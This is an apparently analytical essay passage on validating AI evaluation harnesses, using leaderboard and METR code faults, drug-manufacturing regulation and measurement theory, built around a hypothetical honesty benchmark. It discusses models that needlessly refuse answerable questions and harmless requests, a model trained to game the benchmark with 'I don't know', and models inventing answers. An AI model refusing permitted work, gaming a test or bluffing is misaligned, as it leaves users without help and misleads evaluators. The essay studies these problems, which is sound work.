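The clearest documented case is the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted after finding faults in how the harness read answers to 1,324 difficult maths problems. The harness expected answers in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Models that introduced a correct answer with different wording often got no credit. The harness also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to just 0.

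After a three-line code change to switch to a new answer parser, models were credited with solving 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains were very uneven across models. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in a box notation that the old parser couldn't read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

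Whether the rule about the final sentence was a fault depends on the harness's intended use. A harness for testing whether models follow a format should enforce it. Hugging Face wanted to know how good the models were at maths, so the rule didn't suit the harness's purpose. Misreading an equation would be a fault in either case. A stand-in model that gave correct answers in many forms would have exposed both problems.

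METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, had a fault in its analysis code. METR summarizes an agent's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It calculates the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's stated method chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, with some weighting of the tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the code also applied a penalty based on β² that the stated method didn't include. The penalty made the curves too shallow and tended to raise the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing it in March 2026 lowered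 recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

METR could have looked for this fault with a statistical version of the stand-in model, by generating many results from a known time horizon and checking that the code recovered it. That test wouldn't settle the larger uncertainties, because it checks whether the code implements the method correctly, not whether the method is right. METR estimates that task selection often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that reasonable alternatives to its curve would lower recent figures by up to 35%.

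*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that extracting answers with a single text pattern introduced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points on one benchmark, enough to change the ranking of the setups being compared. The main results were unaffected because their code checked that each extracted letter was one of the permitted options. The researchers found this and similar faults only by reading the exact text the models had received and by comparing how many usable responses remained after extraction failures, which is a good reason to report the number of usable responses along with the percentage.

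### When the model's answers vary

Performance qualification tests the harness in real conditions, with a real model and a normal workload. This is harder than qualifying a tablet press because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the developer can't require the same score every time. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses its words, but setting it to zero doesn't remove the variation completely. NAAIMES notes that the way a provider groups requests for processing can still affect the responses.

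To test the grading separately from the model, the developer runs the real model once, stores its responses and grades them several times. A rule-based grader should give identical marks each time. If another language model does the grading, its marks may vary, and the developer should measure how often they change. NAAIMES also recommends checking an AI grader's marks against human judgements on a representative sample, since a grader can be consistently wrong.

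For repeated live runs, the developer needs an acceptable range, and the average score alone isn't enough to set one. Suppose the model always admits ignorance on 320 questions, never does on 40, and does so half the time on the remaining 40. Its average score is 85%. If its responses are independent, the standard deviation between runs is

√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 400 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points. Another model might have an 85% chance of admitting ignorance on every question. Its average is the same, but the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.85 × 0.15)/400, or about 1.8 points. A difference of four points between two runs would therefore be suspicious for the first model and fairly ordinary for the second.

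To tell these models apart, the developer has to ask each question several times. METR runs each task six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The statistical models in NIST AI 800-3 separate a model's inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. Only the inconsistency matters when testing a harness on a fixed set of questions, but predicting the score on new questions requires allowing for both.

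Conditions outside the harness can also change. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but it hadn't formally measured the effect. It recommends spreading runs over different times and days. Comparing a small trial run with published results can also reveal problems. Hugging Face found its parser faults while investigating Qwen models that scored far below their developers' reported results.

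### Deviations, release and later changes

A deviation is any result that differs from the expected one, and the developer records it even if the repair takes a minute. FDA gives an example of a complete record for a spreadsheet that graphs product defects. During exploratory testing, a user typed text into a field meant for numbers, and the row immediately showed an error. The manufacturer added a rule that allowed only numbers and repeated the test. The record, which would fit on about a page, includes the deviation and the repair, the intended use, the risk assessment, the version, the tests, the conclusion, the tester's name, and the date. FDA also prefers the software's existing logs over printed copies and screenshots.

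For the failed-call fault, the record would include the developer's expected score (85.0%), the harness's reported score (76.5%), and the reason for the difference: the harness graded 40 failed calls as invented answers. After repairing the code, the developer would repeat all five tests, since changing how the harness handles failed calls could easily affect the total or the stored responses.

A strange result can come from the AI system being evaluated rather than from the harness. *Position* describes scores that repeatedly stopped at 90.5% of the best known result. The evaluators suspected their own software, but the limit came from a component that the AI system kept choosing. Adjusting the harness to remove the limit would have introduced a fault.

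At release, a named person reviews the record and declares a particular version acceptable for its intended use, with an explanation of any open issues. FDA recommends a separate review and approval "when appropriate", and it is reasonable to require one when a harness's results are used to decide whether a model goes on sale.

Any later change to the code, questions, marking rule or computing environment needs a decision about which tests to repeat. NAAIMES recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for an addition or adjustment and the third for a bug fix. Even a bug fix can change every published score, so the size of the version change doesn't show how much testing or rescoring is needed.

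One model's history on the Open LLM Leaderboard shows how a published score can come to disagree with its detailed records. In July 2024, invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on the difficult maths problems. Hugging Face later corrected a parsing fault and recalculated the scores. The leaderboard then showed 0.31, or 31%, but MaziyarPanahi reported in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that the detailed records gave a much lower figure. A member of the leaderboard team replied that they had perhaps not updated the details at the same time. Under change control, the recalculation wouldn't have been complete until the leaderboard and the detailed records agreed.

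Replacing the whole harness takes more work. When METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, it also enlarged its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models using the new framework and tasks, which avoids comparing scores from the old system with scores from the new one.

Repeating a known test after each change is often the quickest way to find an accidental fault. In *Evaluation Method of Leaderboard*, a forum discussion about an AI competition, a participant resubmitted the same code and couldn't reproduce its earlier score. The organizers found an error and regraded recent submissions. The developer of the 400-question harness can do this check deliberately by rerunning the stand-in model and confirming that it still scores 65.0%.

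### What a passed validation entitles the developer to say

If the harness passes its tests and the developer has resolved the deviations, the report can say:

> We validated version 1.0.1 of the harness, in the recorded installation, for reporting what share of a named model version's answers to these 400 questions count as admissions of ignorance under our written marking rule. The harness met all five requirements.

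Even if this statement is true, the code may still contain faults, because the tests covered a limited number of situations. The statement also applies only to the version and installation that the developer tested. To report a particular score, the developer also needs the records of that run, including the model version and any failed calls. If the model admitted ignorance on 340 questions and no calls failed, the developer can add: "In this run, the harness marked 340 of 400 responses as admissions of ignorance, a score of 85.0%."

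## Where fitness for intended use stops short of construct validity

The developer of the 400-question harness can now show that the software correctly reports how often a model admits ignorance. The developer's original conclusion, though, was about honesty. It is natural to wonder whether a more thorough validation could have supported that too, with more requirements, more tests and a stricter reviewer. There is an argument that it could not:

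1. System validation shows that a system meets the requirements of its stated intended use.
2. Somebody must be able to check each requirement objectively.
3. No single observation settles whether a score measures a construct such as honesty.
4. The developer must therefore either replace "measures honesty" with something checkable, which leaves open whether that thing is honesty, or keep the requirement and accept that nobody can sign it off by testing the software.

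I think the conclusion is roughly right, but some of the premises are too strong as they stand.

### Testing the argument

Validation can cover unstated needs, because ISO's definition of a requirement includes implied ones. A customer who buys a harness to find out whether a model is honest has that need even if the specification omits it. But a reviewer can't compare the evidence with a need that nobody has stated, so in practice an unstated need is a reason to rewrite the intended use to include it.

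A requirement can be "objectively checkable" even if the check is neither certain nor mechanical. A company can run a trial to check whether new staff can operate a machine after one day's instruction. A requirement can also be statistical, such as "the grader agrees with human graders on at least 95% of responses". FDA warns that software testing alone is "often insufficient" to establish that software is fit for its intended use, so it also recommends preventing defects during development. Validators therefore already depend on inference and judgement, but they need to agree beforehand what would count as meeting the requirement, so that two competent people who look at the same evidence can reach the same verdict.

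The argument depends mostly on the premise about constructs, which is easy to overstate. No single observation proves that software is correct, since a harness that marks 400 responses correctly may still get the next one wrong. The important difference is that the developer testing the software knows in advance that the stand-in model should score 65.0%.

To test the honesty claim in the same way, the developer would need a model with a known amount of honesty. The closest substitute might be a model trained to claim knowledge it lacks. If that model still scored high, it would be a serious mistake to read the score as honesty. But the developer would know only which behaviour they had trained. They still wouldn't know whether that behaviour is all of dishonesty, or even a typical part of it, which is the question they started with. And no one could say whether the correct score for such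 a model was 20% or 40%.

That leaves the choice in the last step. Suppose the developer replaces "measures honesty" with a checkable requirement: across a large set of models, the score must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with a panel of experts' ratings of honesty. This is much more demanding than a test of the arithmetic. Even so, meeting it shows only that the score tracks the ratings. Let a be the correlation between the score and the ratings, and b the correlation between the ratings and honesty itself, which nobody can observe. The correlation between the score and honesty can then lie anywhere in the range

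ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, this gives 0.48 ± 0.48, a range from 0 to 0.96. The value could be 0 if, for example, the experts respond partly to honesty and partly to a modest tone, while the score reflects only the tone. The developer could narrow the range by learning more about what the experts' ratings measure, but that is another question about a construct.

The developer could instead close the gap by defining "honesty" as the share of these 400 questions on which a model admits ignorance. "The model is 85% honest" would then mean only that it admitted ignorance on 340 of them, but most readers would take it to mean much more.

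Even if "measures honesty" is listed as a requirement, a software tester can't verify it by testing the code. If the harness labelled the score "modesty" instead, every test of the marking and the arithmetic would give the same result. Evidence about which of the two the score measures has to come from outside the code.

### Training records and competent staff

A worked example in the FDA's guidance on software assurance shows the same gap in an ordinary business system. A device maker buys a commercial learning management system to manage, record, track and report on staff training. It assesses the supplier, then considers two groups of functions. The first controls access, assigns courses and reminds people about unfinished training. The second records evidence that people have completed their training and produces reports.

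In the example, the manufacturer decides that neither group poses a high process risk, because a failure would damage the integrity of the quality record but would not foreseeably compromise safety. Unscripted testing is therefore enough. The testers try to get around the access controls and "break" the record-keeping, for instance by deleting the audit trail (the log of who did what and when). They also check the reports. The manufacturer then documents the tests, resolves any problems and declares the system acceptable.

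None of this work shows that the operators learned the material. Suppose the system correctly reports that 196 of 200 operators, or 98%, have completed the course on sterile filling. A supervisor then watches all 200 at work and finds that only 150 can do the job properly. The software has still passed every test, because 98% was the correct completion rate. A manager who took 98% to be the share of competent operators would be wrong, and a better audit trail would not have prevented the mistake.

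A quiz at the end of the course might not help much. Even if the system marked it perfectly, a quiz about the written procedure may measure memory of the procedure rather than the ability to keep a sleeve away from an open vial.

Recording who finished a course is a legitimate use of software, and FDA isn't wrong to treat it as one, since other rules deal with competence. ISO 13485, the quality standard that FDA's device regulations now incorporate, separately requires manufacturers to evaluate whether their training worked. For drug makers, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes a direct test of sterile technique. Operators carry out all the interventions of a real filling run with a nutrient medium in place of the drug, and growth in the medium reveals contamination. Drapeau has seen such a run fail because of an operator's technique when the equipment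 was fine. Competence at sterile filling therefore has something close to a criterion, which honesty lacks.

FDA's risk analysis wouldn't expose the gap. It rates a software function by what could happen if the function fails "to perform as intended", and it directs manufacturers to causes such as bad configuration, poor security, damaged data and operating errors. A system that records completion flawlessly never fails in this sense, so the analysis doesn't cover the manager's misreading. Likewise, the developer of the 400 questions would list dropped calls and misread responses as foreseeable failures, but would not list the difference between admitting ignorance and being honest, because that problem remains even when everything works.

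This is a limit of one kind of risk analysis. FDA distinguishes this analysis from the risk analysis for a medical device itself under another standard, ISO 14971, in which manufacturers consider hazards in normal conditions as well as after a fault. AI evaluators could borrow that wider approach and ask what might go wrong if the harness works perfectly and everyone believes the score. For the 400 questions, the developer might release a model that readily admits it doesn't know what a ferryman ate for breakfast but invents drug doses.

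### If the intended use is to measure honesty

A defender of system validation could reply that the argument works only because the developer chose a conveniently narrow intended use. Validation is supposed to show that engineers built the right system, and readers of the developer's report want to know about honesty, while few care about a count of admissions for its own sake. The developer should therefore have written "measures how honest the model is about the limits of its knowledge" as the intended use.

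With that intended use, a harness that counts admissions but doesn't measure honesty would fail validation, however good its code. The definition of validation doesn't restrict the evidence to software tests, so experiments on other models and comparisons with other measures of honesty can also provide objective evidence. The 2014 testing *Standards* tie validity to the proposed use of the scores, which seems very close to an intended use. On this view, construct validity is the part of validation that concerns what the scores mean, and developers who test only the software haven't finished validating.

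Much of this is correct. The definitions are wide enough to include constructs, and a narrow statement of intended use can be evasive. If the developer's staff call the result "the honesty score" in every release meeting, a document that describes it as a count of admissions doesn't describe its real use. A similar problem could arise in another of FDA's examples, in which a manufacturer treats the reporting functions of a data-analysis program as lower risk, partly because nobody intends to use the reports for quality decisions. If managers started using them that way, the original assessment would no longer apply.

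The reply also implies that a developer who writes "measures honesty" as the intended use and then runs only stand-in tests has failed by the standards of system validation itself. A reviewer could reject the claim without using any psychology.

But accepting the reply makes the validator's job much larger. The validator first has to define honesty precisely enough that evidence could count against the claim. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model is honest if it guesses without saying so and happens to be right, and about whether it matters if the model "knew" it was guessing. The definition chosen affects which evidence is relevant.

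The validator also has to set a pass mark in advance. The stand-in model provides an exact score to check against, but no such standard exists for how closely the evaluation's score should agree with other measures of honesty, or for how many failed predictions are too many. Validity is a matter of degree, while a release form offers only "acceptable" and "not acceptable". The validator can still choose a threshold, but has to justify it in terms of the decision that people will make with the score.

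Failed tests also become harder to resolve. If the harness reports 64.75% for the stand-in model, the developer fixes the marking. But when a model scores high on the 400 questions and then bluffs in another test, the fault could lie in the questions, the other test or the assumption that honesty is a single stable quality of the model. Recording a "deviation" on the form doesn't show which of these to fix.

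Change control may be the most awkward part. Suppose interpreting the score as a measure of honesty held up well for ten models. Another company then trains an eleventh model to say "I don't know" whenever a question mentions an obscure person, and its score rises to 99%. The harness hasn't changed and still passes every test, so the change-control record is empty, but this model's score doesn't mean what the other models' scores meant. To keep the harness validated for measuring honesty, the validator would have to reconsider the interpretation for each new model, and new models are what people use the harness to test.

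So the reply is right that, by definition, validation includes construct validity when the intended use names a construct. A narrower version of the original argument still holds, because testing the software can't supply the extra evidence that construct validity requires. That evidence has to come from studying the models and building a case for the interpretation. Somebody with a background in measurement will probably have to judge that case, since a software quality department has no special expertise in assessing honesty.

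### Draft Annex 22 and the defective vial

Many cases fall between counting responses and measuring honesty. In some, an AI model's output makes a claim about the world that somebody can check. The proposed Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing guide, on AI in medicines manufacture, mostly deals with cases like this. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, an inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex in cooperation with PIC/S.

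The annex dates from July 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments and was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the Commission a final text, and the minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026) give early 2027 for publication. The details below may therefore change.

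Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to examine photographs of filled vials and reject the defective ones. A crack is a criterion people can check without the model, for example by magnifying the glass or testing for leaks. Under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the manufacturer would first describe the intended use in detail, including the common and rare variations in the images. Before testing, it would have to set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The test data would have to represent the full range of use. The manufacturer would have to verify the labels ("cracked", "sound") to a "very high degree of correctness", perhaps with several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests.

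These rules can expose faults that an overall score hides. Say the test includes 300 defective vials, and the model rejects 291, or 97%. The human inspectors it would replace catch 95%, so the model looks like an improvement. But all nine of its misses are among the 30 vials with hairline cracks, so it catches only 70% of those. The draft allows separate acceptance criteria for such subgroups and calls for enough data in each. Thirty vials provide little evidence even if the model catches every crack. A model that misses 9.5% of hairline cracks in the long run would still catch all 30 about one time in twenty, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

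PIC/S goes further and wants the manufacturer to review the features behind the model's decisions before approving the results. If staff photographed every defective vial on the same scratched tray, a model could learn to recognize the tray and reject all 300 vials without detecting a crack. More varied test data might expose this, as might a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the decision. Here a regulator of computerized systems is concerned with something very close to validity, because a high score isn't enough if the model relied on the wrong features.

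A case in Pharmaceutical Online shows why such a review is worth having. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes a client whose AI tool classified manufacturing incidents by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the team compared several months of results, it found that the tool had rated every incident at one site as medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool rated incidents lower when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of the incidents should have been rated high risk. The ratings didn't mean the same thing at the two sites, even though the software hadn't crashed or lost a record.

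The client could establish this because people could go back and classify the incidents correctly. The approach in Annex 22 works only if someone can verify the labels. People can check the automatic grader's marks on the 400 questions against the marking rule, so a developer could test the grader much as a drug maker tests the vial inspector. But if five experts all labelled a whole model "honest", their agreement would show only that their ratings were consistent, because the same modest tone could have impressed them all.

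In this draft, PIC/S mostly uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, and the "test" has to show fitness for the intended use.

### Why the draft excludes language models

The July 2025 draft says that manufacturers should not use large language models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft's reason is that these models can give different outputs for identical inputs. Manufacturers may use them in less critical applications if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit the intended use. The rule applies to using language models to make medicines, so it doesn't forbid evaluating them or imply that their scores are meaningless.

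Variable output is also a poor way to separate fitness from meaning. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate variable processes, such as potency tests that use living cells, by describing the variation, setting limits and monitoring it. He thinks language models are hard to validate for other reasons, two of which affect what a good result means. A manufacturer usually can't inspect the data that an outside company used to train the model, so it can't show that the data excluded its test cases, and a correct answer might come from memory. And if staff ask the model to explain its decision, the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer, which makes the review of features much less informative.

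The exclusion may not last. ISPE asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses when manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference in April that many other commenters also opposed a blanket ban. At the end of June, EMA held a workshop on whether "guardrails", meaning controls that catch or contain bad outputs, could make these models acceptable. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how to validate models that keep adapting, and whether some critical decisions are ones where no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

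If EMA permitted the use of a language model, that wouldn't settle what the model's outputs are good evidence of. Drapeau contrasts a model that finds and summarizes past manufacturing incidents with one that determines the probable root cause of a new incident. The model and the records could be the same for both. A quality team can check a summary against the records, but it may have to investigate the factory to check a proposed cause. Evidence for the first use therefore doesn't automatically support the second. Psychologists make a similar point when they say that one validates an interpretation for a particular purpose.

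### Where medicines regulation already asks about meaning

Drug regulators often ask what a score means, but they usually do so in guidance about measurement and use other terms for it.

Laboratory chemists call one version of this problem a lack of specificity. ICH Q2(R2), an international guideline on validating analytical procedures, defines specificity as the ability to measure the intended substance when other expected substances are present. Suppose a tablet contained 100 mg of a drug, and after two years 8 mg has turned into a breakdown product that absorbs light in the same way. An instrument that measures the absorbed light will still report 100 mg. Even if the instrument is perfectly calibrated and its software is faultless, that number is the combined amount of drug and breakdown product, not the amount of drug. Chemists look for this fault by degrading samples with heat or acid,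 and by comparing the results with those of a different procedure.

Checking whether a drug assay also responds to the drug's breakdown product is much like checking whether an anxiety test also measures vocabulary. The chemist has a large advantage, though, because a chemist can weigh out pure drug and breakdown product to make a mixture of known composition, whereas nobody can prepare a person with a known amount of anxiety.

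Digital health researchers divide the work more explicitly. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2020 for wearable sensors and similar devices, with three parts: verification, analytical validation and clinical validation. For a wristband that counts steps in a trial of a heart drug, they would look like this:

| Part of the scheme | What the researchers check | Possible evidence |
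|---|---|---|
| Verification | The sensor records movement accurately | Tests on a machine that shakes it at known speeds |
| Analytical validation | The algorithm turns movement into a correct step count | Comparison with steps that an observer counts |
| Clinical validation | The step count reflects the patients' state of health | Studies of patients with milder and more severe disease |

A wristband can pass the first two checks and fail the last, for example if patients with severe disease walk as much as the others because they live further from the shops. AI evaluators could use a similar division. They would check the harness's arithmetic instead of the sensor, the automatic grader instead of the algorithm, and whether the score reflects honesty instead of health. The last check would still be the hardest, because evaluators lack the kind of independent evidence about honesty that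 doctors have about illness.

FDA's guidance on clinical outcome assessments, which measure how patients feel, function or survive, comes closest to psychology's meaning of "validation". The agency's 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes covers construct validity as well as content validity, which concerns whether the questions represent the thing being measured. A company that wants to claim that its drug reduces fatigue has to show, partly by interviewing patients, that its questionnaire covers what fatigue is like for them. It also has to show that the scores relate to other measures as expected.

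If patients answer that questionnaire on a tablet, the company also needs evidence that when a patient enters 7 for tiredness, the database stores a 7 under the right name and date. This evidence has to come from software tests, because the interviews with patients don't check what the database stores. But those tests can't show that a patient who enters 7 is more tired than one who enters 4.

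## Arguing from a score to a conclusion about the model

The developer of the 400 unanswerable questions has a harness that counts correctly, and the model admitted ignorance on 340 of them, or 85%. Concluding that "the model is honest about the limits of its knowledge" requires an argument. Around 1990, the American measurement theorist Michael Kane worked out a practical way to build one. The developer first writes down each step from the responses to the conclusion, with its assumptions. Kane calls this the interpretation/use argument. The developer then collects evidence on whether the assumptions hold, which produces the validity argument.

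Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) complain in *The interpretation-use argument* that researchers in medical education often report selected pieces of evidence without laying out the argument that the evidence should support. The researchers can still call their test "validated", but Cook and Hatala (2016) point out in *Validation of educational assessments* that the label means only that somebody collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

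### Settling the conclusion and the decision

Suppose the developer has to decide whether to release the model as an assistant that answers customers' questions with nobody checking. The model will harm customers if it invents answers or withholds ones it knows. The developer therefore defines the construct, honesty about the limits of its knowledge, as the extent to which a model says it doesn't know when it doesn't, and doesn't say so when it does. The developer counts a model as knowing an answer if it gives the correct answer every time when told that it must answer. Other people might define "honesty" or "know" differently, but they can now see what they disagree with.

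*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats this definition as a separate stage. Its framework, adapted from political science, has four levels. The background concept is everything that people might mean by "honesty", and the systematized concept is one explicit definition that connects it to observable behaviour. Then come the measurement instruments (here the questions, the marking rule and the grader) and finally the measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments. For example, two well-known stereotyping benchmarks left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Separating the levels also lets more people take part. A customer-service manager who can't read the grader's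 code can still object that a definition of honesty ignores needless refusals.

The developer also has to decide how far the conclusion should reach. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues require more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A claim about other questions of that kind mainly needs good coverage of the subjects and evidence that the result holds in other conditions. A claim that high scorers would also pass a PhD qualifying exam needs a comparison with results on such exams. A claim about general reasoning needs evidence about a construct, including a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to behaviour. The researchers concede that AI research lacks an explicit theory of this kind. The framework is useful in practice because a benchmark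 that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. The developer could claim only that the model "admits ignorance on about 85% of questions like these" and skip most of the work below, as long as nobody reads that as a claim about honesty.

### The chain of inferences

Kane usually lists four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. As Raymond and colleagues stress, he meant them as examples rather than a checklist. Language testers commonly add an "explanation" inference when the conclusion is about a construct, and Kane himself used five inferences for theoretical constructs, according to *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*. The developer needs the explanation inference because calling the model "honest" is a way of explaining why it responded as it did.

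| Inference | What the developer concludes | Rival explanation | Evidence that could rule out the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks show which responses admit ignorance | The grader accepts hedged guesses as admissions | Comparison with people's marks |
| Generalization | The model would score about 85% on other questions of this kind | The 400 questions share a few telltale phrasings | New questions from other writers |
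| Explanation | The model says it doesn't know because it doesn't | The model declines most questions of any kind | The same count on questions it can answer |
| Extrapolation | The model behaves this way with customers | Customers' questions contain fewer hints that it should decline | Experts' check of real conversations |
| Decision | The developer should release the model | Needless refusals cost more than the avoided errors save | Comparison of both costs across candidate models |

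The conclusion in each row is the starting point for the next, so a failure in any row leaves the rows below it without support. Even a good argument of this type isn't proof. Raymond and colleagues lay theirs out using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a conclusion stands unless an exception applies. In Toulmin's example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless he has become an American citizen. In the developer's argument, the rival explanations are the exceptions.

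Cook and Hatala advise starting with the most questionable assumptions, which here are in the explanation row. That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because the grader is the easiest thing to study and a developer could spend a month on it.

### How far the validated harness gets

System validation supports part of the scoring inference. The tests with the stand-in model showed that the harness stores responses intact, follows the marking rule and adds up the marks correctly. They don't show that the rule is sensible. Suppose two people read all 340 responses that the harness marked as admissions and agree that 16 of them are really guesses that express doubt, such as "I can't be certain, but he had porridge". Without those 16, the score would be 324/400, or 81%. If the written rule counts any expression of doubt as an admission, the harness worked correctly and the developer has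 to change the rule.

Those tests don't support any of the later inferences. The stand-in model would have produced its expected score even if every question had been about the same narrow topic, the real model had declined every question, or releasing the real model would be a serious mistake.

A software fault can still ruin the whole argument. Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with a measure of demeaning text that adds up counts of several linguistic patterns. An audit of the instruments might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, and they class this as a threat to validity. They are right, because the total would no longer measure demeaning text as defined. So the harness's validation records belong in the validity argument, as evidence for its first row.

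### Other questions of the same kind

If the 400 questions are a random sample of unanswerable questions, the usual 95% interval for the model's score is

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.85 ± 0.035

or roughly 81.5% to 88.5%. But nobody draws questions at random from all the unanswerable questions in the world. The developer more likely wrote 40 templates ("What did [name] eat for breakfast on [date]?") and filled in each of them ten times. A model that declines one question about breakfast will probably decline the next, so 400 such questions contain less information than 400 unrelated ones. If the correlation between marks within a template is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, and the interval widens to about 6.7 points either side.

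The wider interval still doesn't cover kinds of question the developer never thought of. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can work with by hand, so a language model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME problems wouldn't reveal this. To look for a similar gap in the 400 questions, the developer could ask people outside the team to write a hundred new ones without seeing the originals.

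### What the model does when it knows the answer

The 400 questions test only half of the developer's definition. To test the other half, the developer collects ordinary factual questions, tells the model that it must answer each one, and keeps 400 that the model gets right on five separate attempts. The model knows these answers by the developer's definition. The developer matches the new questions to the old ones in length and subject, then runs them through the same harness with the model's usual instructions, which leave it free to decline.

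The model declines 240 of the 400, or 60%.

The harness worked correctly. It presented all 800 questions, marked the responses according to the rule and calculated the rates accurately. The two rates differ by 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 points either side, so whether the model knows the answer does affect its response. But a model that says "I don't know" to 60% of the questions it can answer would also say it to many questions it can't answer, even if it couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

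How much of the 85% comes from this general habit depends on how the habit works. On the simplest account, the model declines a fixed share h of all questions regardless of what it knows. On the rest, it answers when it knows the answer, and when it doesn't, it admits ignorance with probability k. Then

h = 0.60 and h + (1 − h)k = 0.85, so k = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

On this account, habit produced 240 of the 340 admissions, or 71%, and the model recognized its own ignorance on the other 100.

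Another explanation, borrowed from the psychology of perception, is that each question produces some amount of internal uncertainty in the model, and the model declines to answer when that amount passes a threshold. If uncertainty follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of question, decline rates of 85% on unanswerable questions and 60% on answerable ones mean that average uncertainty is only 0.78 standard deviations higher for the unanswerable ones. The high score then comes mostly from a low threshold.

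The developer can't tell from two percentages which account is right, but an experiment might show it. The developer could instruct the model to answer more readily, until it declines only 5% of the questions it can answer, and then ask the unanswerable ones again. If the fixed-habit account is correct and k stays the same, the score should be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.625, or 64%. If the threshold account is correct, the score should fall to about 19%, even though the model would be just as good at telling the two kinds of question apart. On either account, the original 85% depended heavily on how readily the model declines, so the developer can't treat it as a measure of the model's honesty.

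The model may have been honest when it said it was unsure of those 240 answers. Getting an answer right five times when told to answer doesn't show that the model was confident in it. The developer could investigate by asking the model to state its confidence in each answer. If the model was honest, it still judged its own knowledge poorly, and customers will still go without answers it could have given them.

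Messick's 1989 chapter on validity names the two ways a test can miss its construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ reliably for reasons unrelated to the construct. The habit of declining is an example, and its effect is reliable because the habit recurs every time the developer repeats the test. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. The original evaluation left out questions the model can answer. It also left out questions that have answers the model doesn't know, which are the ones a customer is most likely to ask.

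Messick accepted that every test has both faults to some degree. A fault becomes serious when it changes the conclusion or the decision. He had earlier given the example of a teacher reading a spelling test aloud. A child who leaves the page blank has failed to spell the words, but the teacher can't conclude that the child is unable to spell without ruling out deafness, inattention and boredom. Likewise, the second set of questions doesn't change the fact that the model admitted ignorance 340 times. But concluding that the model is honest required ruling out the rival explanations, and at least one of them wasn't ruled out.

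### Comparisons with other measures

The developer can also look for the general habit by testing many models. Scores on the 400 questions should agree with other measures of honesty about knowledge (psychologists call this convergent evidence), but not too closely with measures of something else (discriminant evidence).

Say the developer tests 30 models. Across them, the score has a correlation of 0.5 with a second measure of honesty about knowledge, namely how well each model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. That looks encouraging. But the score also has a correlation of 0.8 with how often the models decline harmless requests, such as writing a birthday poem, and those refusals in turn have a correlation of 0.5 with the confidence measure. Holding refusals constant, the correlation between the score and the confidence measure is

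(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.19

so most of the encouraging agreement was agreement about refusing. With only 30 models, many of them probably related to one another, none of these figures is precise. An apparent 0.8 could easily be 0.65.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske warned that two tests may agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different things. A second benchmark that also rewards "I don't know" would agree with the first, but the agreement would show very little, so the developer compares the score with stated confidence instead.

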